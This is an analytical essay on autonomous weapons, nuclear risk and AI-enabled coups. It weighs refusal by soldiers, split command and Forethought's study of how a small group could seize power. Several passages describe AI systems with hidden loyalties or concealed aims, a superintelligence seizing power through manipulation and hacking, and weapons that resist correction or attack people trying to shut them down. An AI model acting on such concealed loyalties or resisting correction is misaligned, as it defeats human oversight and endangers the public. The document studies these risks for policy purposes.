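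Past deaths are a poor guide here because a very destructive event may be too rare to have happened yet. Most of the tournament's participants put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the definition, and some used the rule of three. Under this rule, if something has not happened in *n* years, a forecaster can be about 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is no more than 3 ÷ *n*. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that ceiling is 3.9 percent a year, which would add up to about a 95 percent chance by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 4 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent a year. The historical record is consistent with both rates, so most of the difference must come from judgment.

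Some participants tried to narrow the range by listing near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessing how likely each had been to end in war. That method has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, and governments may still be keeping some secret.

### The case for a high rank

Aguirre argues for ranking autonomous weapons high partly because of how likely someone is to use them. Nuclear weapons destroy what an attacker might want to seize and kill children along with soldiers, which helps explain why leaders have not used them since 1945. A swarm of autonomous weapons would leave buildings standing. It could also select people by uniform, face or ethnic group, which Aguirre thinks would make mass killing easier for an attacker to justify. If Aguirre is right, better software for telling people apart could make these weapons more dangerous.

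Aguirre also points out that small drones are becoming cheaper and more capable, while nuclear weapons have changed much less. The Cuban missile crisis came only 17 years after the first nuclear test, which shows how quickly a new weapon can lead to near catastrophe. The war in Ukraine supports the part of this argument about use, since armies there have readily used cheap, precise drones. But they have used them mostly against each other, which is little evidence of whether a government would use them to massacre a city.

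Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Christian Ruhl's 2022 guide for donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they make other dangers worse. They speed up decisions, lead commanders to trust machines too much, and add complexity that makes accidents more likely. Military competition could also push countries to neglect the safety of more advanced AI. On this view, most of the deaths would come from a war between great powers, so the number of people a drone can kill hardly affects how the risk ranks.

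Choussat's case depends on who owns the weapons. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons and would gain little from swarms, so a ranking made in Washington might put drones near the bottom. A smaller state that could not otherwise threaten a superpower's cities would gain much more.

### The case for a lower rank

Maas and colleagues ranked autonomous weapons well below AI's effect on nuclear war, mainly because of production and cost limits that the war in Ukraine has since loosened. They considered whether a few drones could do outsized damage by hitting something vital, such as a nuclear power plant, a narrow shipping canal or a future system for cooling the climate. They concluded that this could cause a regional or even global disaster, but were not sure it would kill a million people. They also noted that an attacker would not need autonomous weapons for such an attack.

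Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, argued in a 2017 forum post that campaigners should not oppose autonomous weapons. (Bogosian disclosed having just started on a research proposal for the US Army.) One common worry is that governments would go to war more often if they had no soldiers to lose. Bogosian replied that if half of the people killed in wars are civilians, replacing all the soldiers with machines would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. In Bogosian's model, this would happen only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. Bogosian thought total deaths could either rise or fall.

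The calculation leaves out the chance that one of the extra wars becomes nuclear. In a later debate over Aguirre's argument, a sceptic estimated that automation might save 650,000 lives over three decades by cutting the 87,000 yearly deaths in wars involving states by a quarter, but conceded that the effect on nuclear war looked much more important.

Other critics regard autonomous weapons as a distraction from superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Bogosian argues that a superintelligent system trying to seize power could manipulate people, hack computers, design diseases or build its own robots. In Bogosian's view, taking away the army's drones would hardly slow it down, so anyone worried about extinction should work on controlling the system itself.

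Turchin disputes the distraction argument. A system that was only somewhat smarter than people might not have time to invent its own weapons, and would use whatever weapons it found. A standing army of robots would also reduce the intelligence needed to kill everyone. Turchin illustrates this with a three-line program that finds a human, kills the human and repeats. The example seems to exaggerate how easily such a program could run an army, which needs charging, repair and transport. But Turchin does identify a gap in the argument, which assumes that the dangerous system would not need human weapons.

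The distraction argument also covers only part of the danger. A general could misread a clash between two drone forces and order an attack, regardless of what a superintelligent AI could do without drones.

### Counting the same war twice

Aguirre agrees with Maas and colleagues more than their rankings suggest, since both think the gravest danger comes through escalation to nuclear war. A forecaster's estimate for nuclear war should already include any wars that military AI helps to start, so a separate estimate for AI weapons may count the same deaths twice.

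A forecaster might give nuclear catastrophe a 4 percent chance by 2100 and think that 0.5 percentage points of that risk would not exist without military AI. The risk can be classified by the weapon that kills or by what starts the war, but a list that mixes the two counts the 0.5 points twice and comes to 4.5 percent.

| Method | Nuclear weapons | Military AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the weapon that kills | 4% | 0% | 4% |
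| By what starts the war | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Mixed (wrong) | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Adding an estimate of the risk from military AI to one for nuclear weapons can easily count some wars twice. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025), a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's report on the greatest threats to humanity, treats military AI as a risk of its own and names its use in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term danger.

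Sorting the wars by cause does not fully solve the problem, because a war can have several necessary causes. Suppose an AI system raises a false alarm, and a president launches because the missiles are on high alert. Either better software or a lower state of alert would have prevented the war. Each fix can fairly be credited with the whole reduction in risk, so the two reductions add up to more than the risk itself. Analysts should therefore measure each cause by how much the total risk would fall without it, and should not add these figures together.

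Where AI weapons rank depends heavily on the method. If swarms had a 10 percent chance of killing 100,000 people in one attack by 2100, that would be 10,000 expected deaths. The 0.5 percentage points of nuclear risk attributed to military AI in the example would mean at least four million, and still 40,000 if the forecaster had overestimated that contribution a hundredfold. On these invented but not extreme numbers, autonomous weapons are a minor danger by the first method and a major one by the second. Military AI could also reduce nuclear risk, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest.

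### Where would extra effort do the most good?

Donors and governments often care less about the size of a risk than about how much of it they could remove:

benefit of extra effort = size of the risk × share of the risk that the effort removes

If $10 million of work would remove a thousandth of a 4 percent risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.004 percentage points. If the same money would remove a hundredth of a 0.5 percent risk, it lowers the chance by 0.005 points, so the smaller risk is the better one to spend it on. Neglect can count in a problem's favour for this reason, because the first people to work on it may find easy improvements that nobody has tried.

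Founders Pledge argued in 2022 that the effect of autonomous weapons on nuclear stability was neglected. The largest organizations concentrated on harm to civilians, and few people studied nuclear stability or received money to do so. It also thought that campaigners had put too much effort into a legally binding ban. It recommended research and practical agreements to reduce misunderstandings, starting with the states most likely to use the weapons. Governments pay much more attention now, as the UN vote on nuclear command in December 2025 and the American and Chinese summits of 2026 show. The claim of neglect is therefore weaker, although those meetings may not have funded the research that Founders Pledge wanted.

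Another reason to work on these weapons, according to Aguirre, is that governing them would be practice for governing more general AI. Both involve races between rivals, government secrecy, and systems that can behave in ways their makers did not predict. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, and Aguirre thought no strong industry was lobbying for one. An agreement on these weapons should therefore be easier to reach than one on general AI, and it would provide experience and institutions for the harder negotiation.

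Critics replied that companies might well develop the most powerful AI for science or business, where a weapons treaty would not apply. They added that an unworkable treaty might use up goodwill that governments would need later. Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out this way and cited the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement countries can learn from. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated the convention, weakens that example.

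One of the critics' predictions, that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, has held up well. Ukraine's many drone makers now have a strong interest in the outcome. But, as Aguirre hoped, military and general AI both came up at the September 2026 summit between the United States and China.

In *On AI weapons*, a longer review, Bogosian (2019) still found autonomous weapons more likely to do good than harm, with a lot of uncertainty, and still advised against spending effort to stop them. But Bogosian considered who would control the weapons in a struggle for power inside a country a more important and more neglected question than accidents and moral dilemmas, and argued that people worried about AI weapons should shift their attention to it. The tournament's figures for catastrophe and extinction don't capture this risk because they count only deaths, so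 a bloodless takeover by whoever commanded the weapons would add nothing to either.

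## Could autonomous weapons let a few people control a whole army?

Rulers need soldiers to use force, and soldiers can refuse. Refusals have stopped some coups and massacres, and a ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order. Autonomous weapons that obeyed a single chain of command would remove this check.

Nuclear weapons already give a few people control of enormous force, but a president can't use a nuclear missile to arrest a parliament or clear protesters from a square. Autonomous weapons could pick out individual people, which would make them far more useful against a ruler's own population.

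### When soldiers refused and when they obeyed

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided force, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote had succeeded partly because the soldiers and police acted passively.

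Refusal can also spread. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment mutinied after the army had killed civilians. Nearby regiments would not fire on the mutineers, the mutiny grew, and the tsar abdicated within days. Some historians attribute the revolution's success to this, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, a review of research on violence.

The Chinese army's first attempt to clear the Tiananmen Square protests, in May 1989, failed amid what the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation describes as confusion, shirking and insubordination. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters and later went to prison for it. On the night of June 3, troops shot their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people. Xu's army took part under other officers, so refusal may only delay a massacre if a ruler can replace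 those who refuse.

Rulers can also recruit soldiers who are unlikely to refuse orders. In the uprisings of 2011, Egypt's military abandoned the president, while Bahrain's stood by its rulers (Neu 2018). Bahrain's rulers belong to the country's Sunni minority and had filled the security forces with Sunnis, many of them foreigners, while most of the protesters were Shia.

Human soldiers can overthrow good governments as well as abandon bad rulers. In 2013 the Egyptian army removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, during huge protests against him. Some officers had been discussing his removal with opposition groups for months, according to *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, an openDemocracy essay by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Replacing soldiers with machines would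 therefore remove a threat to elected governments as well as a check on them, and which matters more depends on the country. Soldiers in established democracies almost never attempt coups, so the check matters more there.

### How much refusal matters

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. It found that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The later book of the same name (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) gives shifts in loyalty, including in the military, as one reason.

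*How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, by cmarmitage, reports that defections by the security forces made a campaign 46 times likelier to succeed, a figure often cited alongside this research. It presumably means 46 times the odds, not 46 times the probability, because otherwise campaigns without defections could succeed no more than about 2 percent of the time, and many have won without them. If a campaign without defections had a one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, then 46 times those odds would be 23 to 1, or a 96 percent chance.

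Even read that way, the number probably overstates the effect. Soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be falling, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. The underlying data are also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed them in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns work much better than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan corrected their tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August paper whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". But this dispute is mostly about whether protesters should stay peaceful, which matters less here than whether governments fall when soldiers stop obeying. The cases above suggest they often do.

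Soldiers who disobey mostly do so quietly. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts soldiers who stand by as defectors, and finds that widespread defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) finds that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. Peaceful crowds therefore depend on soldiers doing their jobs badly, and autonomous weapons have no motive to do that.

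Even without autonomous weapons, governments can reduce the risk that their forces will refuse orders. *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, by the political scientist Dworschak, examines how governments divide up their security forces. Earlier research had found that splitting them into parallel units causes grievances and makes defection more likely. Dworschak argues that the effect is different when each unit has its own specialty, such as riot control. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarizes peace research, moving from minimal to moderate specialization in an average country cut the likelihood of defection during a year of conflict from 76 to 14 percent. Autonomous weapons would take the old practice of guarding against refusal further, but a ruler who already has a specialized and loyal police force might gain little from them.

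### A simple model of refusal

Suppose a ruler needs *k* military units to carry out an unlawful order, and each unit refuses with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do.

chance that every unit obeys = (1 − p)^k

Suppose each unit independently refuses with probability *p* = 0.1. All twenty units then obey with probability 0.9^20, or 12 percent, so a plan that needs all of them will probably fail. Replacing 18 of them with machines that never refuse would leave only two units that could refuse, and both would obey with probability 0.9², or 81 percent.

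The 10 percent figure is invented, and real refusals are not independent. They tend to come in clusters or not at all, because soldiers hear the same news and watch what other units do. One mutiny makes the next less dangerous to join, while a unit surrounded by obedient ones has good reason to obey because it expects punishment for refusing.

Suppose the government looks secure four times out of five, and each unit then refuses orders with probability 0.02. The rest of the time it looks shaky, and each unit refuses with probability 0.42. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1. The model should also allow for a ruler who can do without some units, because few plans need all of them.

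| What the ruler needs | Success if refusals are independent | Success if refusals cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 units | 81% | 84% |
| All 20 of 20 units | 12% | 53% |
| Any 15 of 20 units | 99% | 82% |

When refusals cluster, all 20 units are much more likely to obey, so the simple model overstates how much protection a large number of units provides. But a ruler who can spare five units is worse off with clustering. More than five units hardly ever refuse together if refusals are independent, but if they cluster, half the army may refuse at once when a weak government is in crisis. Mass refusal is closer to what happened in 1917, and it is probably the main way soldiers limit rulers who have large armies.

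Machines could remove this protection without replacing the whole army. In this model, a ruler who needs 15 units and has 15 made up of machines always succeeds unless the five human units fight back.

### Ten million drones

Amodei made this worry prominent among AI executives. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that autocracies have always been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks a swarm of millions or billions of drones could defeat any military and suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

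Amodei worries most about abuse by the Chinese government, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Democracies have laws against turning the army on their own people, such as the Posse Comitatus Act in the United States, which restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home. He is concerned that AI tools would need so few people to run them that a government could get around such laws. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive, and public commitments by companies not to build or stockpile weapons privately.

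In an interview on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagined 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He did not rule out building such a fleet, since an adversary might have one, but he wanted a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". A week later, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported the same warning, along with a comparison to soldiers, who can question an unlawful command.

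Ukraine and Russia together build somewhere between 6 and 16 million drones a year, so a fleet of 10 million is not as far-fetched as it sounds. The obstacle is finding enough people to operate them. At today's staffing of three to six people per drone, keeping 10 million in the air would take 30 to 60 million people, more than all the world's armed forces have on active duty.

Nobody has come close to running such a fleet alone. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, describes Chinese footage from January of one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Amodei's fleet would be 50,000 times larger. DroneXL calls the step from 200 to 20,000 drones a matter of engineering. That may be right, but directing drones in a test is much easier than having them find and attack people. Launching a large drone campaign today also still requires supply chains, legal authorization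 and a hierarchy of officers, and any of the people involved could object.

DroneXL also predicted in March that a Western government would soon propose a formal but non-binding limit on the number of drones per operator. If an army kept to a limit of 200, Amodei's fleet would need 50,000 operators, enough for their refusal to matter. But an operator watching 200 drones that choose their own targets may not know what they are about to do, so the limit would not ensure that any operator could judge an order.

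### The Forethought study

The most detailed account of how a small group might seize power this way is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such robots exist yet. The paper identifies three risk factors.

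| Risk factor | Who could most easily exploit it | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state and senior officers | AI that follows the law; several officials control the weapons |
| AI systems with a hidden loyalty | Heads of leading AI companies or projects | Independent audits; several suppliers; strong security |
| A few people alone have the most capable AI | Company executives and senior officials | Sharing capabilities widely; government oversight |

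Robot soldiers could end up openly loyal to a head of state without anyone plotting a coup. In one of the study's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey the president even when an order is illegal and could help bring about a coup.

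An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution while serving someone else. Researchers have already trained models to conceal an aim in simple ways. Forethought says this deception is currently basic and easy to detect, and that building it into a prominent system without colleagues noticing would be very hard. It expects both obstacles to weaken as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people would be there to notice. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought does not claim to know whether they will keep up with concealment.

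Even if the army never buys autonomous weapons, a group with far better AI than everyone else might hack into weapons that others control, or secretly build its own. Building a private army has always taken many workers over a long time, so governments could notice and stop it. Secretly building weapons with AI is the most speculative of the study's routes, since it needs automated factories as well as highly capable software.

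A coup would not require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. The same inaction that protects peaceful crowds can therefore also protect people staging a coup. With autonomous weapons, the plotters would no longer need to recruit even those few battalions.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about what would happen after a seizure of power. A dictator who takes power with human soldiers has to keep them happy, and a general strike can halt the economy. If AI systems did the fighting and the work, a ruler could discard even close allies, and protest might have no effect. If the ruler's country led in AI, he might extend his control to other countries too.

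A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove the proposed safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this, but replies that one party can't remove some safeguards, such as terms in a contract with an outside supplier, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. Yoon's attempt supports the first point, since he could send soldiers to the assembly but couldn't cancel its power to overrule him. The second point is harder to check because nobody records the coups that leaders considered and dropped.

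### Machines still need people

A drone army would still need people to charge batteries, replace motors, deliver ammunition and update software. At one technician per 100 drones, a fleet of 10 million would need 100,000 technicians, who could strike or sabotage the machines. For any weapon that exists today, this seems a strong objection to the idea that a few people could control a whole army.

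A coup may be over in a day or two, and drones charged and armed beforehand would need little help from technicians in that time. The technicians would probably learn what the drones were doing from the news. They would also be far from the crowd, and agreeing to change a battery is easier than agreeing to shoot a protester. They would therefore be a slow check, better at bringing down a dictatorship after some months than at preventing one.

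The people who update a robot army's software are a weaker check on its leaders than the people who repair its machines, because a single update can reach every machine at once. Each of 100,000 soldiers can disobey, whereas a small team might be able to change what 100,000 robots do. A larger team would be a stronger check only if changes needed approval from several members.

Forethought goes further and expects that robots will eventually do the repairs. If they could, the objection would fail completely, but that would require general-purpose robots that work reliably without people, a much bigger step than a drone that can choose a target. Armies will probably be able to automate shooting well before they can automate repairs.

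### Splitting the command

A country could design its weapons to accept an order only if several people approve it. Forethought proposes sending orders through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or requiring the approval of several senior officers, possibly with a judge who can veto an order. It also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

The same arithmetic applies to officers as to units. Suppose five officers share control, and each is unreachable 5 percent of the time in wartime.

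| Rule | Unlawful order passes if each officer refuses 10% of the time | Unlawful order passes if each refuses 50% of the time | Enough officers are reachable for a lawful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 59% | 3% | 77% |
| Any three must approve | 99% | 50% | 99.9% |

Requiring every officer's approval protects better against a coup, but it leaves the army unable to act almost a quarter of the time, which no general would accept. Letting any three approve solves that problem but provides almost no protection if the officers rarely refuse. The officers' character matters at least as much as their number, and a president who can dismiss them can keep doing so until the remaining ones agree, so a judge or legislator would be a better choice to hold some of the keys.

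Splitting command over a weapon between several people can offer only limited protection, as it does with nuclear missiles. Launching from an American missile silo takes two officers, but they are not supposed to consider whether the order is wise. This rule stops a rogue officer but not a president. A split command over drones would have to limit the president as well, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes drones attractive.

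An alternative is to divide the weapons themselves among separate commands, so that nobody holds enough for a coup. If a few battalions can carry out a coup, each share would have to be small. The commanders could also become rivals, and such rivalries have led to civil wars in countries with divided armies.

### Weapons that refuse

The remaining proposal is to build autonomous weapons that can refuse orders, as soldiers can. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping to the law. Forethought would like autonomous weapons to judge for themselves and sometimes refuse, even when a commander insists that an order is legal. Machines might be better at this than conscripts, whose families can be threatened.

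The law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. A president and a legislature may each claim authority, and a drone designed to refuse illegal orders has no obvious way to determine who is right. A leader could also use AI to write justifications designed to get past the drone's rules. Any weapon that refuses illegal orders will also refuse some legal ones by mistake. Commanders would probably demand a way to override these mistakes, and whoever held the override could use it to make the weapons obey illegal orders.

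Ten million drones running the same software would also almost always refuse or obey an order together, so in the model they count as one unit. If the software obeyed an unlawful order 10 percent of the time, the ruler would control the whole fleet 10 percent of the time.

Forethought's proposal to use several suppliers would make a ruler less likely to get the whole fleet but more likely to get part of it. Suppose three independent companies each supply a third of the fleet, and each company's software has a 10 percent chance of wrongly obeying the ruler. The chance of the ruler getting the whole fleet falls from 10 percent with a single supplier to 0.1 percent, and the chance of getting at least two thirds falls to 2.8 percent. But the chance of getting at least a third rises to 27 percent. If a third is enough for a coup, having three suppliers makes a coup easier, unless the other two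 thirds would fight to stop it.

A weapon that fought to stop a coup would be deciding for itself whom to attack. Aguirre points out that people may be unable to correct intelligent weapons that can disobey, while weapons that always obey remove a barrier to terrible orders. A drone that can refuse to fire on a crowd is reassuring, but if it misreads the situation, the same ability could lead it to lose a battle or kill the people trying to shut it down.

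The dilemma is less severe if a weapon can refuse an order only by doing nothing. It could land and switch itself off when it judged an order unlawful, but it could not attack anyone on its own initiative. This would imitate the shirking that Dahl and her colleagues found so common in peaceful uprisings, without letting the weapon change sides. An enemy might learn to trigger the shutdown by making lawful orders look unlawful, so armies would be more willing to accept it in weapons they use at home than in weapons they use abroad.

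Even if an autonomous weapon is built to refuse some orders, a president could order technicians to remove the refusal function. If the weapon lets them, the safeguard lasts only until somebody powerful wants it gone. If it resists them, nobody can repair a weapon that has wrongly identified its lawful commander as a usurper. The safer choice is probably to let people change the weapon, but only with approval from a court or legislature. Neither the president nor the weapon could then decide alone whether to keep the function, but this would protect the public only as long as technicians refused to make unapproved changes.

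## Is it safer for few or many states to hold such weapons?

Courts, officers and technicians may restrain a ruler at home, but they offer other countries little protection. If only one state holds a decisive weapon, it can threaten all the others, and none can retaliate effectively. If many states hold it, none can dominate the rest, but more leaders might use it, more depots could be robbed, and more crews could make a mistake.

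If each holder independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing a catastrophe through attack, theft or accident, the chance that at least one of them does so rises with the number of holders.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 9 | 36% |
| 18 | 59% |
| 40 | 86% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the table assumes that a holder is equally careful whether or not anyone can retaliate. If a lone holder had a 1 in 100 chance each year, the risk over 50 years would be almost 40 percent, slightly worse than with nine more cautious holders. The only two nuclear attacks, in August 1945, came when a single country had the bomb, but one case can't establish that a lone holder is less careful. The United States was already fighting a world war, and it did not use the bomb again in the four years its monopoly lasted.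 The best number of holders depends on how each behaves when others are armed, and most of the argument over nuclear weapons has been about that behavior.

### One owner for the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. By March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had a detailed plan. They thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could be used to make a bomb. It would scatter the plants among many countries, so that no country would be left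 holding all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. He wanted the authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives, and he wanted certain punishment for violators, with no country able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. Punishment had to be quick, he argued, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

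Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb first and destroy every existing one within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the plan was effectively finished.

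The order of steps in Baruch's plan was a serious point of dispute. Henry Wallace, then the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. The plan began with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have given up one of these while the Americans kept their bombs and could still withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Many American officials did not much want the plan to succeed, because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

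Stalin probably wanted international control of atomic weapons even less. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but placed it under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 in the world.

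Even if both sides had signed, an international body would still have held a monopoly. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected that any such body would probably be American in practice. This was a reasonable fear, since the United States dominated the UN in 1946, and it would apply to any later plan for a single owner.

A state about to lose its monopoly may also attack to preserve it. Sagan (2001) recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that the Truman administration considered and rejected a preventive war after the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1950 the Air Force dismissed a general who publicly called for one, but in 1954 its chief of staff recommended one. President Eisenhower refused, partly because he thought even a successful nuclear strike would lead to a long and costly conventional war.

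### Five recognised holders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, accepted that some states had the bomb and tried to stop the number growing. It recognises as nuclear states the five that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire one. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

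The first half of the bargain has held up surprisingly well. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz counted seven nuclear states, including Israel and India, and cited an estimate that more than forty countries could build a bomb. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought most countries felt safe enough without the bomb. He thought the best way to dissuade a frightened country, such as South Korea, was to guarantee its security, preferably by stationing American troops there. A few states that hold such weapons can therefore reduce other states' demand for them by promising protection, but only if those states believe the promise. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it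 20 years later.

Disarmament, the other half of the bargain, has gone much worse. The nine nuclear states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000, but some arsenals are growing again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of it. The immediate dispute was over whether the text should criticise Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised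 nuclear states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

India objected to this arrangement from the start. It tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). The treaty had originally run for 25 years, and Singh argued that by extending it forever in 1995, its members had made the five arsenals permanent. He said the five and their allies all lived under a nuclear umbrella, while most of Africa and southern Asia had none, and he asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West. He called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and demanded either disarmament or equal security for everyone.

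Singh's question is hard to answer on its own terms because the treaty's 1967 cutoff is arbitrary. But Pakistan could have made the same argument when it tested its own devices two weeks after India did, and so could any other country with a dangerous neighbour. A critic in Himal Southasian also disputed that India needed the weapons, arguing that its relations with China and others had improved and that it was already safer than it had been ten years earlier. An unfair rule can still be safer than giving every country an equal right to the weapons, although the unfairness makes it harder to keep countries in the treaty.

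### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Waltz went further than Singh and argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was good for everyone. He held that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. A nuclear war could destroy a country, and even a leader who calculates poorly can see that, so two nuclear states have little reason to fight over anything less than survival. Retaliation needs only a few surviving warheads, so a small country can deter a large one without matching its arsenal. A country that can deter an attack also doesn't need to seize land as a buffer. Waltz opposed rapid spread because new owners need time to learn caution, but he thought the world had worried too much about slow spread.

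Waltz found it odd that others predicted disaster from new nuclear states when the old ones had behaved carefully. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, reviews a later version of his argument, which holds that if deterrence failed, a few warheads would shock both sides into stopping.

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that armies and bureaucracies, rather than states, control nuclear weapons, and that they have habits and interests of their own. Stable deterrence requires that nobody starts a preventive war while one side is ahead, that each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and that nobody launches by accident. Sagan thinks military organizations are bad at ensuring any of these. Officers are more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable, which gives them a reason to fight before the enemy gets stronger.

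His best evidence is Brasstacks, an Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87. About 250,000 soldiers and 1,500 tanks gathered near Pakistan with live ammunition, and Pakistan, fearing an invasion, moved its own forces up. Most accounts treat the crisis as a misunderstanding, but one of the senior Indian commanders later wrote that the exercise was a plan to bring about a war, and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had not known. According to an associate of India's army chief, the chief hoped to provoke Pakistan and then destroy its nuclear programme before it produced a usable weapon. Gandhi discussed a pre-emptive attack in January 1987 but decided against it after an adviser argued that there was too much to lose.

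In this episode, the general behaved as Sagan's theory predicts, and the civilians showed the restraint that Waltz's theory predicts. The Kargil war of 1999 is harder for the optimists to explain, because some of them had claimed that nuclear states never fight each other. Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought for about two months to drive them out. But India kept its forces on its own side of the line, and the war stayed small. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones for four days, then stopped.

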